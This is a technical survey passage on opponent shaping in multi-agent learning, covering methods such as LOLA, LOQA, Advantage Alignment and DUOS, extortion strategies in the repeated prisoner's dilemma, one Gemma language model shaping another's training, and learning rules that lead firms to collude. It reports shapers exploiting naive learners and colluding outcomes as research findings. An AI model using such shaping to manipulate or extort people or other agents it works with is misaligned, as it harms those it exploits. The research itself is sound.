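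They also found that M-FOS's update gives too much weight to the current episode relative to later ones. When they trained the same sequence model with each rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in groups that also included naive learners, COALA-PG players learned to cooperate with each other, while M-FOS players ended up defecting. COALA-PG players also earned more in a game where players harvest apples but must spend time cleaning a river to make the apples grow, and they got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning.

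An unbiased gradient can still be very noisy, because every move receives credit for all later rewards in every game. Player 1 also updates only once per series of episodes, after the rival has updated many times. The theorem holds only while the rivals' learning rules stay fixed, so it does not cover a rival that is itself learning to shape others.

### Influence through the rival's action values

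The methods so far either model the rival's updates or observe them. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) instead assumes that player 2, once it has learned, takes action b in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the total future payoff it can expect after taking that action. For instance, player 2 cooperates half the time if cooperating and defecting are equally valuable, and 73% of the time if cooperating is worth 1 point more.

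Player 1 can change Q₂ because part of player 2's future payoff depends on what player 1 does next. If player 1 begins to reward cooperation, cooperating becomes more valuable, and the assumed policy of player 2 shifts towards it. LOQA adds this effect to the usual policy gradient, so that each round contributes

A₁ × [∇₁ log π₁(a | s) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(b | s)]

A₁ is player 1's advantage, the amount by which the round's actions raise its expected payoff above the average for that situation, and π̂₂ is the assumed policy. The first part makes player 1's own good moves more likely. The second changes player 1's policy so that player 2 benefits from repeating the moves that were good for player 1.

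Player 1 needs to know its rival's rewards and estimate the rival's action values, but it doesn't need the rival's parameters or step size. LOQA also avoids second derivatives, which made it much faster than its predecessors. In the Coin Game, it reached each performance threshold at least ten times as fast as POLA and M-FOS. All three of its runs met the strictest threshold on grids of up to 6 by 6, while neither of the other methods met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. But LOQA assumes that the rival responds immediately and in full. A real rival may take many updates to respond fully, or may not choose actions by their value. LOQA also works only when players choose from a finite list of actions.

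Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a change in one number. They drop the factor that makes the assumed probabilities add up to 1, and they estimate player 1's effect on Q₂ from the same record of play that supplies the advantages. An ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO can then use the following modified advantage for round t:

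A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t)

The sum runs over all rounds k before t. A₁(t) is player 1's ordinary advantage, which is all a naive learner would use. The bracket adds up player 1's past advantages, with less weight on older rounds, so it is positive when the game has recently gone better than expected for player 1. A₂(t) shows whether the current round's actions are good or bad for player 2. The constant β sets the size of the effect and reflects how strongly player 2's choices depend on its action values.

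The product is positive if player 1 helps a rival after doing well or hurts it after doing badly. Suppose that β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that cooperating now lowers player 1's score by half a point and raises player 2's by a full point. If player 1's advantage in the last round was 1, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.31, so player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If player 1's advantage in the last round was −1, the modified advantage is −1.31, so player 1 becomes less likely to cooperate. This is close to tit-for-tat, and the players learned a policy that closely resembled it in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

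The added term cannot be zero at every mixed Nash equilibrium, although Duque and colleagues state a theorem that it is zero at all Nash equilibria. Such a result would distinguish their method from LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if its rival's reciprocity is 1/(2γ). If both players have this reciprocity, they are at a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its strategy. Each player's advantage is still positive in rounds when the other cooperates and negative in rounds when the other defects. The added term therefore pushes both players to reward cooperation more strongly, much as LOLA's indirect term does.

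The formula extends easily to larger games. In Commons Harvest, seven players gather apples that stop growing back if the players take too many. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is a random player, and the next best method scored 0.94. The result comes from the best of ten training runs, so it reflects what the method can achieve more than its typical performance.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applies the method to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change and investors choose which companies to fund. With more than two players, the second part of the formula sums over all the other players' advantages. Companies and investors trained this way reached the highest total wealth of the methods compared, and they spent significantly less on mitigation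 than PPO learners for the same final climate risk. However, selfish learning caused little harm in the original simulation, which became a real social dilemma only after the researchers made mitigation spending 70 times as effective. The result is evidence that the method works in a complicated economic game, but it does not show much about how companies would behave under the original assumptions.

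### Reputation

The Reciprocity Gradient, a method from May 2026, also relies on fitted models of other players. The models predict how others respond to a player's reputation, and the player differentiates through them to estimate how its actions will affect the way others treat it. Suppose that helping someone lowers the player's payoff by 1 but raises the probability that others give it help worth 2 by 60 percentage points. The player then gains 1.2 on average through its reputation, so helping is worthwhile.

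This is influence on others' reactions within play. The player gains even if the others follow the same fixed policy throughout, such as helping anyone with a good reputation. An exact naive gradient would include the whole benefit, just as it includes retaliation by a tit-for-tat player, so the fitted models help estimate part of the direct term. To capture the indirect term, they would also have to predict how the player's actions change the rule by which others respond to reputation.

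## One-sided and mutual use of the indirect term

In the quantity game, a firm gains at its naive rival's expense if only it looks ahead, but two firms that both look ahead earn less than two naive ones. Foerster and colleagues (2018) found a different pattern in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They paired naive learners, LOLA learners and second-order LOLA learners, which model their rival as a LOLA learner. The table gives average payoffs per round with exact gradients, with the row player's payoff first.

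| | Naive rival | LOLA rival | Second-order LOLA rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A player who switches from naive learning to LOLA against a naive rival gains 0.71 a round, and the rival gains 0.45 without changing its own rule. If the rival then switches too, it gains another 0.50 and the first player another 0.24. Second-order LOLA earns less than LOLA against both a naive learner (−1.46 versus −1.28) and a LOLA learner (−1.17 versus −1.04). Neither member of a LOLA pair would therefore gain by switching to naive learning or second-order LOLA.

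The comparison covers only three rules, all based on gradients, at one step size. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary using a global search might still exploit LOLA, and M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm, later did. One-sided use also divides the gains unevenly in the table, where LOLA gains 0.72 over the −2 from mutual defection and its naive rival gains 0.46. Other strategies can make the division far more unequal.

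### Extortion

In 2012, Press and Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix the ratio between the two players' gains. Measure each player's gain from −2, the payoff for mutual defection. In a long game without discounting, player 1 can make its own average gain χ times player 2's, for any χ of 1 or more, whatever player 2 does. With the payoffs used here, the formula that Meulemans and colleagues give for player 1's probabilities of cooperating becomes

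- after CC: 1 − φ(χ − 1)
- after CD: 1 − φ(1 + 2χ)
- after DC: φ(χ + 2)
- after DD: 0

where φ is a positive number no larger than 1/(1 + 2χ).

This works because player 1's overall rate of cooperation in a long game is the same whether one starts counting at this round or the next. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the difference between player 1's probability of cooperating in the next round and its action in the present one must therefore average zero. The formula makes this difference equal to φ times (player 1's gain − χ × player 2's gain) after every outcome. After CC, for example, both gains are 1 and the difference is φ(1 − χ). So player 1's gain minus χ times player 2's gain must also average zero.

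Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/3 gives tit-for-tat, which divides the gains equally. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/7, player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 cooperates and never cooperates after player 2 defects. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 averages −0.71 a round and player 2 averages −1.57, so their gains are 1.29 and 0.43.

Player 2 can't do better against this strategy. Player 1's reciprocity is 5/7, so for each unit of cooperation player 2 gives up one point and gets back 1.43. A naive learner will therefore learn to cooperate, although most of the benefit goes to player 1. At the largest permitted φ, the extortioner's reciprocity is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which falls from 1 towards 1/2 as χ rises. A greedier extortioner thus returns less of the other player's cooperation, but its reciprocity stays above 1/2, the level below which the other player would lose points by cooperating.

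An extortion strategy is fixed, and a naive learner gives in to it just by following its own ordinary gradient. Player 1 needs the indirect term, or some substitute, to find the strategy, because rewarding cooperation increases player 1's payoff only after the rival has learned from the reward.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues used extortion to explain why players who shape each other's learning often end up cooperating. Their explanation starts with a shaper that trains only against naive learners and maximises its payoff over a series of the learners' updates. In simulations with exact gradients and one round of memory, these shapers learned to extort, even when they started from always-defect. The formula above fitted the learned strategies closely in 64 runs but fitted random strategies badly.

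When two of these extortioners meet and both use χ = 3, each player's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They begin by earning −2 each. But each faces a rival with a reciprocity of 5/7, so each would profit from cooperating more. In the simulations, the extortioners updated against each other with the ordinary gradient and learned to cooperate.

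Suppose each player responds only to the other's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. When two identical players take small naive steps, (1 − p)² + q² stays constant. A pair that starts at p = 5/7 and q = 0 therefore ends at p = 1 and q = 2/7, which is full cooperation with some forgiveness. Reciprocity dips to about 0.6 on the way but stays above 1/2. If χ is above about 4.6, reciprocity falls to 1/2 before the players reach full cooperation, and learning stops with each cooperating in less than half of the rounds.

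The indirect term, which accounts for a naive rival's learning, gives a player a reason to reciprocate. Once both players reciprocate, their direct terms lead them to cooperate.

This explanation also implies that what shapers learn depends on who they play against. In the simulations, a group of only shapers could not escape mutual defection. The shapers kept their strategies fixed over each series of games, so no shaper could observe another learning, and nothing rewarded them for reciprocating. In a mixed group, play against naive learners pushed the shapers from defection towards extortion, while play against other shapers pushed them from extortion towards cooperation.

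Mutual defection is not an equilibrium of the mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues found that the gradient at always-defect was zero for every probability except that of cooperating after DC. Raising that probability rewards a naive learner for having tried cooperation. Shapers that began close to always-defect quickly learned to exploit this, and later learned to cooperate fully with each other. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium either, because a somewhat different strategy could shape naive learners faster. Players that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

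Recurrent neural networks trained with the COALA-PG estimator on series of 20 ten-round games produced similar results. Three-quarters of their opponents were naive learners and the rest were other shapers, and the networks had to infer from play which kind they faced. They cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, encouraging cooperation early in the series and exploiting it towards the end. When the group contained no naive learners, the shapers defected.

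That neural-network result needs confirmation. In 2026, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method, which has no released code. Their version learned to extort naive learners even faster than the original but did not learn to cooperate in the mixed group. The reconstruction may have caused this failure, which does not affect the simulations with exact gradients.

Naive partners can also benefit from a shaper. In the apple-harvesting game, the naive partners of COALA-PG players did more of the cleaning but still earned more than the naive partners of players trained with the other methods, because players fought less and more apples grew.

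### Why LOLA pairs cooperate when they look only a little way ahead

Pairs of LOLA learners cooperate even though neither is a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each player models its rival as a naive learner starting from the rival's current strategy. After one or two simulated steps, the modeled strategy is still close to the rival's actual one, so the player's gradient combines an incentive to shape a naive learner with a good response to a rival that is itself a shaper.

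With more look-ahead steps, the imagined rival differs more from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. In simulations, pairs of LOLA players cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but got low payoffs when they looked 20 steps ahead. When a new naive learner trained against one of the 20-step strategies, the strategy extorted it into cooperating, so the LOLA players had not simply learned to defect. Their payoffs were low because two extortioners had met, as in the example with χ = 3.

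Mixing the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the payoffs, and at 20 steps the ordinary gradient had 60% of the total weight. As in the quantity game, long foresight helps a player against a learner that will respond to it but hurts against a player with the same plan.

### Models that adapt during a game

A rival can be open to extortion even if its weights never change. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues trained sequence models on 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a fixed strategy with one round of memory, whose five probabilities were drawn at random. The models did not know which kind of opponent they had. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, without predicting anyone's weight updates, and learned to cooperate with each other.

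To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages. A model trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to a good reply. The researchers then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort the frozen one by playing so that cooperation looked like the best reply. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and their weight updates then reinforced the change.

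Two further tests support this account. Models trained without the fixed strategies ended in mutual defection, since they had no reason to learn to adapt. So did models that were given, at the start of the game, either their fixed opponent's exact strategy or a signal that the opponent was another learner. These models did not need to infer anything from their opponent's moves, so the opponent had little to influence.

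The experiment uses no explicit indirect term, because the ordinary gradient already accounts for how a rival with fixed weights adapts. It shows that extortion can also lead to cooperation when the rival adapts within a game. It therefore does not show that players can ignore changes in their rivals' weights.

The training algorithm determines how reliably the route leads to cooperation. Weis and colleagues used a standard method, A2C, and a new one in which the model predicts the rest of the game and favours moves with better predicted results. Both produced cooperation in the full mixed training. But when two extortioners trained with A2C met, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection. All these results come from small networks playing one game.

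### An update rule learned from experience

The shapers described so far learn a strategy. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS, in which a neural network learns the update rule instead. DUOS plays 20-round matches using an ordinary strategy that remembers one round. After each match, the network receives both players' moves and DUOS's own rewards, then changes the strategy's probability of cooperating in each of the five situations. The network is never given the rival's strategy, parameters, learning rule or payoffs.

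The network learned this rule over many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random strategy. At first, 40% of the training weight went to games against a copy of the network, 40% to games against naive learners and the rest to games against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later rounds added opponents built to exploit the current rule. The objective was the payoff over the whole lifetime, so the network could learn to accept a loss in one match if it improved the rival's later behaviour. The rule stayed fixed after training.

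When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. A fixed strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described could also produce unequal cooperation, so Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match onward. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is unusually direct evidence of influence on learning, because it shows that DUOS had obtained the cooperation by changing its strategy as the naive learner changed.

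When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% of the final rounds, including when the copies came from separate training runs. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because during training against itself each copy received credit for the average of the two payoffs, which directly rewards mutual cooperation.

### When different shapers meet

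Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments between DUOS and earlier methods. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows average payoffs per round over 50 matches, with the shaper's payoff listed first.

| Shaper | Against a naive learner | Against DUOS |
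|---|---|---|
| LOLA with a fitted model of its rival | 2.90, 2.60 | 2.76, 2.58 |
| SHAPER | 3.53, 1.57 | 2.13, 1.93 |
| POLA with a fitted model of its rival | 3.75, 1.26 | 1.48, 1.28 |
| M-FOS | 3.88, 1.08 | 2.00, 1.73 |
| DUOS | 3.96, 0.90 | 2.93, 2.93 |

The naive learner's result depends heavily on which algorithm is shaping it. Against LOLA, which looks one step ahead, it scored 2.60, far more than it would get from mutual defection. M-FOS and DUOS, which trained over long series of a rival's updates, took almost all the gains. Against DUOS, the naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which guarantees at least 1.

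Two shapers do not necessarily cooperate. M-FOS and SHAPER scored 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not much more than mutual defection would have given them. Both had trained only against naive learners, which teaches extortion but gives no experience against another extortioner. In the table, DUOS came close to cooperation only with LOLA and with itself.

The damage was greater in Chicken, where both players get 0 if neither swerves. M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 against a naive learner, which swerved and got about 1. Against each other, they earned 0.06 and 0.26. The naive learner finished second of seven in that tournament, narrowly ahead of DUOS, because swerving against an aggressive shaper earns more than crashing into it.

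Four methods played all five games, and DUOS had the highest average score. On a scale where 1 is the best score in a game and 0 the worst, DUOS averaged 0.815, SHAPER 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the naive learner 0.391. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma, second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. In Chicken and Stag Hunt it used the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma.

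DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma tournament although six of its eight rivals outscored it head to head. The tournament ranked players by total reward, so a moderate loss to a shaper does little harm to a player's ranking if the two cooperate some of the time. DUOS's large gains from the naive learner helped, but it would still lead without that pairing, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83.

DUOS showed no sign of shaping in the Coin Game. Lee and colleagues used a different version of the rule there, which could only shrink or reverse the ordinary learning step for each situation. In training, it settled on multipliers of 0.99 to 1.00, which amounts to naive learning. The researchers suggest that this form of the rule was too limited for shaping. DUOS's third place is therefore not evidence that its approach works beyond small matrix games.

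The tournaments also leave out two leading methods that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce. LOQA learned the published policy in one of three runs with its paper's settings and in none of three with its released code's settings. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Advantage Alignment because its code for the prisoner's dilemma was not available, and their version failed in all six runs. SHAPER fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma but stayed in the tournament. The methods also had different information, and M-FOS and the naive learner could see their rival's exact strategy in the matrix games. So the ranking is best read as a comparison of these implementations under one set of rules.

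### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues extended shaping to language models in October 2025. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and each chose its move by producing a single token. The naive model's prompt contained the last round, and its weights were updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt also included how often each outcome had occurred so far. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training reward covered several of the naive model's updates.

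The table gives average payoffs per round after training. The first column is for two naive models, and the second lists the shaper's payoff first.

| Game | Two naive models | Shaper and naive model |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

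The results held in the first three games when the naive model started out with a higher or lower probability of cooperating, or of choosing the corresponding move. The shaper's extra information was not enough to explain them, because a player that received a running summary of the current episode but trained like a naive model did not achieve the same exploitation.

The naive model could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, far more than the 0.10 it received. In matching pennies, it could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by choosing at random. The naive models were therefore far from a best response when training stopped. One likely reason is that a model that nearly always cooperates has little experience from which to learn that defecting would raise its payoff. The evaluation used the strategies from the end of training, so it does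 not show how long a naive model would have stayed in this position if it had kept learning.

In Stag Hunt, shaping helped both players. Two naive models hunted hares in 90% of runs, while a shaper and a naive model consistently hunted the stag. Cooperation in the altered prisoner's dilemma is less surprising, because Garcia Segura and colleagues had changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. In all these experiments the shaper faced a naive model, so they test only one-sided shaping and don't show how two language-model shapers would affect each other.

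### Disagreement about which outcome is fair

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who want to cooperate have one obvious way to do it. Other games have several, and the players prefer different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
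|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives both players 2, whereas Bach leaves the worse-off player with 1. Either choice is defensible, and neither outcome can be improved for one player without harming the other.

Stastny and colleagues trained several pairs of LOLA learners in the repeated game. Players who had trained together coordinated well, but not all pairs settled on the same outcome. The researchers then matched players from different pairs, without further training. In the prisoner's dilemma, these new pairs still cooperated. In the uneven game, players who had learned different outcomes often failed to coordinate, and a player who insists on Bach gets nothing when matched with one who insists on Stravinsky. The same problem appeared in a version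 of the Coin Game with more than one reasonable way to share the coins.

Each LOLA learner had influenced its training partner, but that influence did not help against a stranger whose strategy was already fixed. More learning might help if one of the new partners were naive, because a patient shaper can hold out for its preferred concert, as FURTHER did. Two patient shapers would both have a reason to hold out, like the pairs that crashed in Chicken.

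Stastny and colleagues tried a remedy that did not depend on shaping. They gave each tit-for-tat player a set of standards it would accept, such as the highest total payoff or a more equal division. When a player detected that its partner was following a different standard, it chose again from its own set instead of treating the difference as defection. Coordination then failed only if the two players' sets had nothing in common. But this flexibility can leave a player worse off. If player 1 will accept either concert and player 2 will accept only Stravinsky, they both go to Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 where it might have had 4.

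## Learners that omit the indirect term and still converge or cooperate

Learners can converge or cooperate without the indirect term. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually end up both defecting, and adding the term often leads them to cooperate. But some learners that know nothing about their rivals still converge to the only equilibrium of their game, and others cooperate or collude because of what they remember, how they explore, how fast they change or whom they play with.

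### Firms that do not know they have rivals

Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, studied games in which a shared state changes linearly with the players' actions and their costs are quadratic. Their main example is quantity competition with sticky prices. If p is the current price and Q is the firms' total output, the next price is

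s p + (1 − s)(a − bQ) + noise

where s measures how sticky the price is. Each firm sees only the price and its own output. It believes it is alone in the market, so it fits this equation to its data with its own output in place of Q. It then adopts the output rule that would maximise its discounted profit if the fitted equation were correct, and adds a little random variation to keep measuring its effect on the price. After a long period it fits the equation again, using only the latest data.

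While the rivals' rules stay fixed, the fitted equation describes the firm's own problem correctly, even though its estimates of the market's parameters are wrong. The estimated intercept is lower because it includes the rivals' average output, and the estimated stickiness differs because it includes their response to the price. In one simulated market with s = 0.8, each of two firms at equilibrium produces about 0.65 units more for every unit the price rises. This brings a high price down faster, so the other firm would estimate a stickiness of about 0.76. The rule that maximises profit under these estimates is the best response to the rival's current rule. Like a naive learner's gradient, it accounts for the rival's reactions during play but not for changes in the rival's rule.

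In effect, each firm repeatedly adopts an approximate best response to the others' previous rules. Chu and colleagues prove that the firms converge to the Nash equilibrium if the joint best-response map is a contraction towards it, meaning that when all firms switch to their best responses at once, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks to at most a fixed fraction ζ < 1 of what it was. This condition also guarantees that the equilibrium is unique. The theorem also requires that the price stay stable under every permitted set of rules and that small estimation errors cause only small errors in strategy.

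With a standard exploration schedule and a small enough ζ, the remaining error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of periods, so halving it takes 16 times as many periods. Simulated pairs of firms, with ζ between 0.53 and 0.58, matched this rate closely but earned less than their equilibrium profits while learning. When the price was very sticky, publishing total output made learning about six times as fast, although the firms still took their rivals' current rules as given.

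When the contraction condition fails, the learners can cycle instead of converging. In a market with four firms and apparently a single equilibrium, all 200 runs ended with the firms alternating between two sets of strategies, each the joint best response to the other.

The simple quantity game from earlier shows how such a cycle can arise. With n firms, each firm's best response is half of what remains after subtracting the others' total output from 1. If every firm produces d too much, each best response is too low by (n − 1)d/2. The error halves each round with two firms, but with four it grows by a factor of 1.5 until the firms alternate between producing 1/2 each and producing nothing. Four naive learners taking small gradient steps would settle at the equilibrium of 1/5 each, so the cycle comes from the size of the moves rather than the missing indirect term. With two firms, as shown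 earlier, leaving the term out even helps both firms.

Chu and colleagues also tested a game with two locally stable equilibria. Of 100 runs, 24 reached one equilibrium, 5 reached the other, 36 oscillated and 35 failed because the state grew without limit. This game also violates the requirement that the state be stable, so the failures can't all be attributed to the two equilibria.

### Reaching mixed equilibria by following payoff trends

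At a completely mixed equilibrium, every player uses all its actions with positive probability and is indifferent between them. Such equilibria are hard for simple learners to reach. In matching pennies, for example, players that take very small naive steps circle the equilibrium.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) studies learners that keep variables besides their strategies, such as a running average of each action's payoff. A learner can compare this average with the current payoff, treat the difference as a trend and respond to where the payoff seems to be heading. It doesn't use its rivals' payoffs or model how they learn.

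Take matching pennies with payoffs xy and −xy. Player 1's gradient is y. Suppose each player adds g times the current rate of change of its gradient, so that

- rate of change of x = y + g × (rate of change of y)
- rate of change of y = −x − g × (rate of change of x)

Solving the two equations together shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 2g/(1 + g²). When g = 0, the distance stays constant. The trend replaces the anticipation term, and a player can estimate it from its own payoffs.

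Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every finite game with an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium that meets a regularity condition, some rule of this broader kind converges to that equilibrium when play starts near it. The rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. In a version for players who see only the payoff of the action they took, the strategies converge with positive probability.

However, the right rule depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma describe pairs of four-player games with the same payoff tables but different links between the players, and prove that no rule in a very general class can be locally exponentially stable at the mixed equilibria of both games in such a pair. So even though the players need not know each other's payoffs, whoever chooses their learning rule may need to know a good deal about the game.

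A mixed equilibrium is also not always worth reaching. If two players get 1 for matching each other's choice and 0 otherwise, they average only 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium can be stable only if at least one player's extra variables are unstable when that player learns alone. In one example, a player with such a rule settled at the mixed equilibrium against its partner, but when one action always gave 1 and the other always gave 0, the same rule led it to choose the action that gave 0.

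### Exploring less after earning more

The learners so far reach an equilibrium without choosing among several. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a rule that does select one, although no player predicts how its rivals will learn. Each player holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. After a long stretch of play, it may test whether the belief fits what it observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability

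ξ^f(V)

where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted payoff the player expects under its belief, and f is a positive increasing function. A player that expects to earn more therefore explores less.

The uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky shows the effect. The players' payoffs are 4 and 1 at Bach, and 2 each at Stravinsky. Suppose the players have no memory of earlier rounds and f gives the payoff per round. With ξ = 0.01, player 2 explores after 1 in 100 successful tests at Bach, while player 1 almost never does. At Stravinsky, each player explores after 1 in 10,000 successful tests, so at least one of them explores about once in 5,000 rounds of testing. Stravinsky therefore lasts about 50 times as long as Bach, or about 500 times as long with ξ = 0.001.

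One player's exploration can upset an equilibrium, because its new strategy can make everyone else's belief fail. The players then draw new beliefs at random and may end up at any equilibrium. How much time they spend at each one in the long run therefore depends on how long it survives, which depends on its least satisfied player. As ξ tends to zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value of f(V). Total payoff has no effect, so these learners favour Stravinsky even though Bach has the higher total payoff.

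The theorem rests on several conditions:

- Payoffs and the game's transitions change smoothly with the rivals' strategies.
- Players respond almost optimally to their beliefs, use strict tests and choose from a fine enough grid of beliefs. Any set of beliefs that passes the tests is then close to an equilibrium.
- Play can get from any state of the game to any other, so players can gather evidence about all of them.
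- What a player observes is enough to tell its rivals' possible strategies apart.
- Every player has some belief that would lead it to act in a way that contradicts everyone's expectations. This is what allows one player to upset an equilibrium.
- Test errors are much rarer than exploration, which requires long stretches of play between updates.

The function f can also differ between players. Suppose player 1's f is a quarter of its payoff, and player 2's is still its full payoff. The lowest value of f is now 1 at Bach and 0.5 at Stravinsky, so the players favour Bach and player 1 gets 4. Player 1 does better because its f is lower for the same payoff. Its updates contain no indirect term, but if it had chosen its f to gain this advantage, it would be shaping its rival through its choice of learning rule.

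### How the same rule produces collusion

Wang and Wu apply their theorem to firms that repeatedly choose quantities and remember the last L public signals of everyone's output. This memory creates equilibria that the one-shot game doesn't have. As in the earlier example, patient firms can keep output low by threatening to produce more if any firm deviates. They then earn more than at the one-shot equilibrium, so under Wang and Wu's rule they explore less when they collude than when they compete, which makes the collusion last.

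They prove that, for suitable learning parameters, every outcome that survives as ξ tends to zero is collusive if the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough. They call an outcome collusive if the lowest profit among the firms is higher than the lowest profit at the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each firm's profit can come arbitrarily close to an equal share of the monopoly profit. The guarantee is weaker for unequal firms, because a firm that would do well under competition could earn less in a collusive outcome.

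The one-shot equilibrium must be strict, some other set of outputs must give every firm a higher payoff, and all firms must use the same f. The firms must also be able to restart the game repeatedly from an empty history to test their beliefs about its opening rounds, which firms in a real market can rarely do.

Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value of f(V) if the learning parameters stay the same. A firm that remembers L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest, so every equilibrium available with L signals remains available. These values are what firms expect under their beliefs, and they may differ slightly from the firms' actual profits.

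Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions, based on a theorem about the share of time firms spend at each outcome in the very long run, as exploration becomes extremely rare. The rarer exploration is, the longer firms can stay at a competitive equilibrium before they leave it, so the theorem doesn't establish that they would collude within any realistic period.

### Populations with slow learners

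In a large population, differences in learning speed alone can produce cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive learners who all played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Each player started with random values of p and q, its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. When all the players had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When different players had different rates, between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, they came to cooperate almost always after cooperation and about half the time after defection.

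In both populations, reciprocity, p − q, was zero on average at first, so cooperation brought no advantage and every player's q fell to its minimum. The outcome then depended on how many players still had a high p. Slow learners that had started with a high p had hardly changed it by then, whereas too few players in the population with equal learning rates had kept theirs.

A small number of highly reciprocal players can have a large influence at this stage. From the gradient that Wolfe and Plotkin give, a partner with reciprocity r₂ changes a player's incentive to raise p in proportion to

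(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

where r₁ is the player's own reciprocity and both players' q is close to zero. If r₁ is 0.9, a partner with reciprocity 0.9 contributes about 21 and a partner with reciprocity 0.1 contributes about −0.5. One highly reciprocal partner therefore outweighs almost 40 others, because two such players go on cooperating for many rounds once they start.

Here, slow learning replaces the indirect term. A shaper keeps rewarding cooperation because its update accounts for how its rival will learn from the reward. A slow learner's gradient favors stopping, but the learner changes so slowly that the others have time to learn. This works only if learning rates vary enough. Wolfe and Plotkin also found that variable rates let cooperation recover after a disturbance, and proved that it cannot recover when all the rates are equal.

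### Gradual updates by a pair of learners

Slow change can also affect two players with the same learning rate, though not always in favour of cooperation. Martucci and colleagues studied learners that estimate the long-run value of each action from their own rewards. A player usually takes the action with the higher value and sometimes a random one. After each batch of play, it moves the values it acts on a fraction α of the way towards its new estimates. With α = 1, it replaces the old values entirely.

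Suppose a player currently values defection 1 point more than cooperation. With α = 0.1, it will switch to cooperation after 3 batches if its new estimates put cooperation 4 points ahead, and after 16 if they put it only 0.25 points ahead. With α = 1, it would switch after one batch either way. When updates are gradual, the changes with the largest advantage therefore tend to come first, and an early change by one player can alter what is best for the other before the other has switched.

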